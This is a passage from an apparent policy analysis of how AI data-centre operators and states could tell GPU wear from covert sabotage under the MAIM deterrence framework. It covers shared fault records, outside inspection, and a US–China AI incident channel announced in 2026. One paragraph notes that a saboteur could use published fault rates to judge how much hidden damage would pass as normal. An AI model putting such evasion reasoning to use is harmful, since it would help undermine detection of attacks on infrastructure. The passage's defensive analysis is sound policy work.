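Better fault records are probably the most useful remedy. An operator that knows how its own GPUs age is less likely to mistake wear for an attack, and will notice sooner when faults exceed their normal rate. It can also keep these records without anyone else's agreement.

Ordinary fault detection should be compatible with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, but operators need fault detection for worn chips anyway, so rivals shouldn't see it as one. It would make covert sabotage harder but do little to protect a data centre from an open attack, so the threat MAIM relies on would remain.

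If operators shared fault statistics, they could estimate the background rate more precisely. ByteDance's 13 faulty GPUs imply a true average of between 14 and 46 a month for a fleet of 100,000. If ten operators with the same chips and the same checks each contributed a record like ByteDance's, the range would narrow to about 22 to 32. Their chips, workloads and tests would differ, so the improvement would be smaller. Shared records could also show that the same model of GPU had started failing at companies in several countries, which would make a manufacturing flaw or a bad update a more likely explanation than an attack on one of them.

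However, a saboteur could also use precise figures to judge how much damage would pass as normal. Operators could reduce this risk by publishing totals for each chip model several months late and keeping their alarm thresholds private. Rival states would also have to worry that the figures were false, though a state that uses the same GPUs could check them against its own figures.

Outside examination could help establish whether a GPU's errors were caused deliberately. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections of AI projects, eventually by AI inspectors that could check a site without revealing its secrets. These inspections would assess whether a project is dangerous, but a neutral laboratory could in principle test failing GPUs under similar rules, though it usually couldn't identify who was responsible.

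Getting states to accept outside inspection is difficult. MIRI describes a circular problem in MAIM: states would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but they would first need good information about the rival's project to make that threat credible. Arnold warns that the access needed to monitor a rival's progress could also allow industrial espionage. States might agree more easily to send a few failing GPUs to an outside laboratory, which would learn much less than inspectors inside a data centre.

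### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that they also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "Super Intelligence". InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) says the announcement gave no starting date for the channel. The announcement also did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share.

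US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

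Such a channel could be useful before a government retaliates. A bare denial would be worth very little, because a guilty state would almost certainly deny sabotage just as an innocent one would. Evidence that the other side's GPUs of the same model were failing in the same way would be worth much more, especially if engineers could check it. The two countries could also warn each other about a faulty firmware update that affected both.

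But slow hardware corruption may not fit the channel's purpose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. Covert damage to GPUs doesn't clearly belong to either group, and when faults rise gradually, there is no obvious moment to send a warning.

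Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules that make its large AI companies disclose serious incidents. The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. The disclosure rules would have to cover unexplained clusters of faults as well as sudden emergencies, because otherwise a company that treats faulty GPUs as routine maintenance would have nothing to report.

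Triolo also thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A government might need to share fault records, for example, to show that its suspicions were reasonable, but the records would also reveal how much sabotage could go unnoticed in its fleet.
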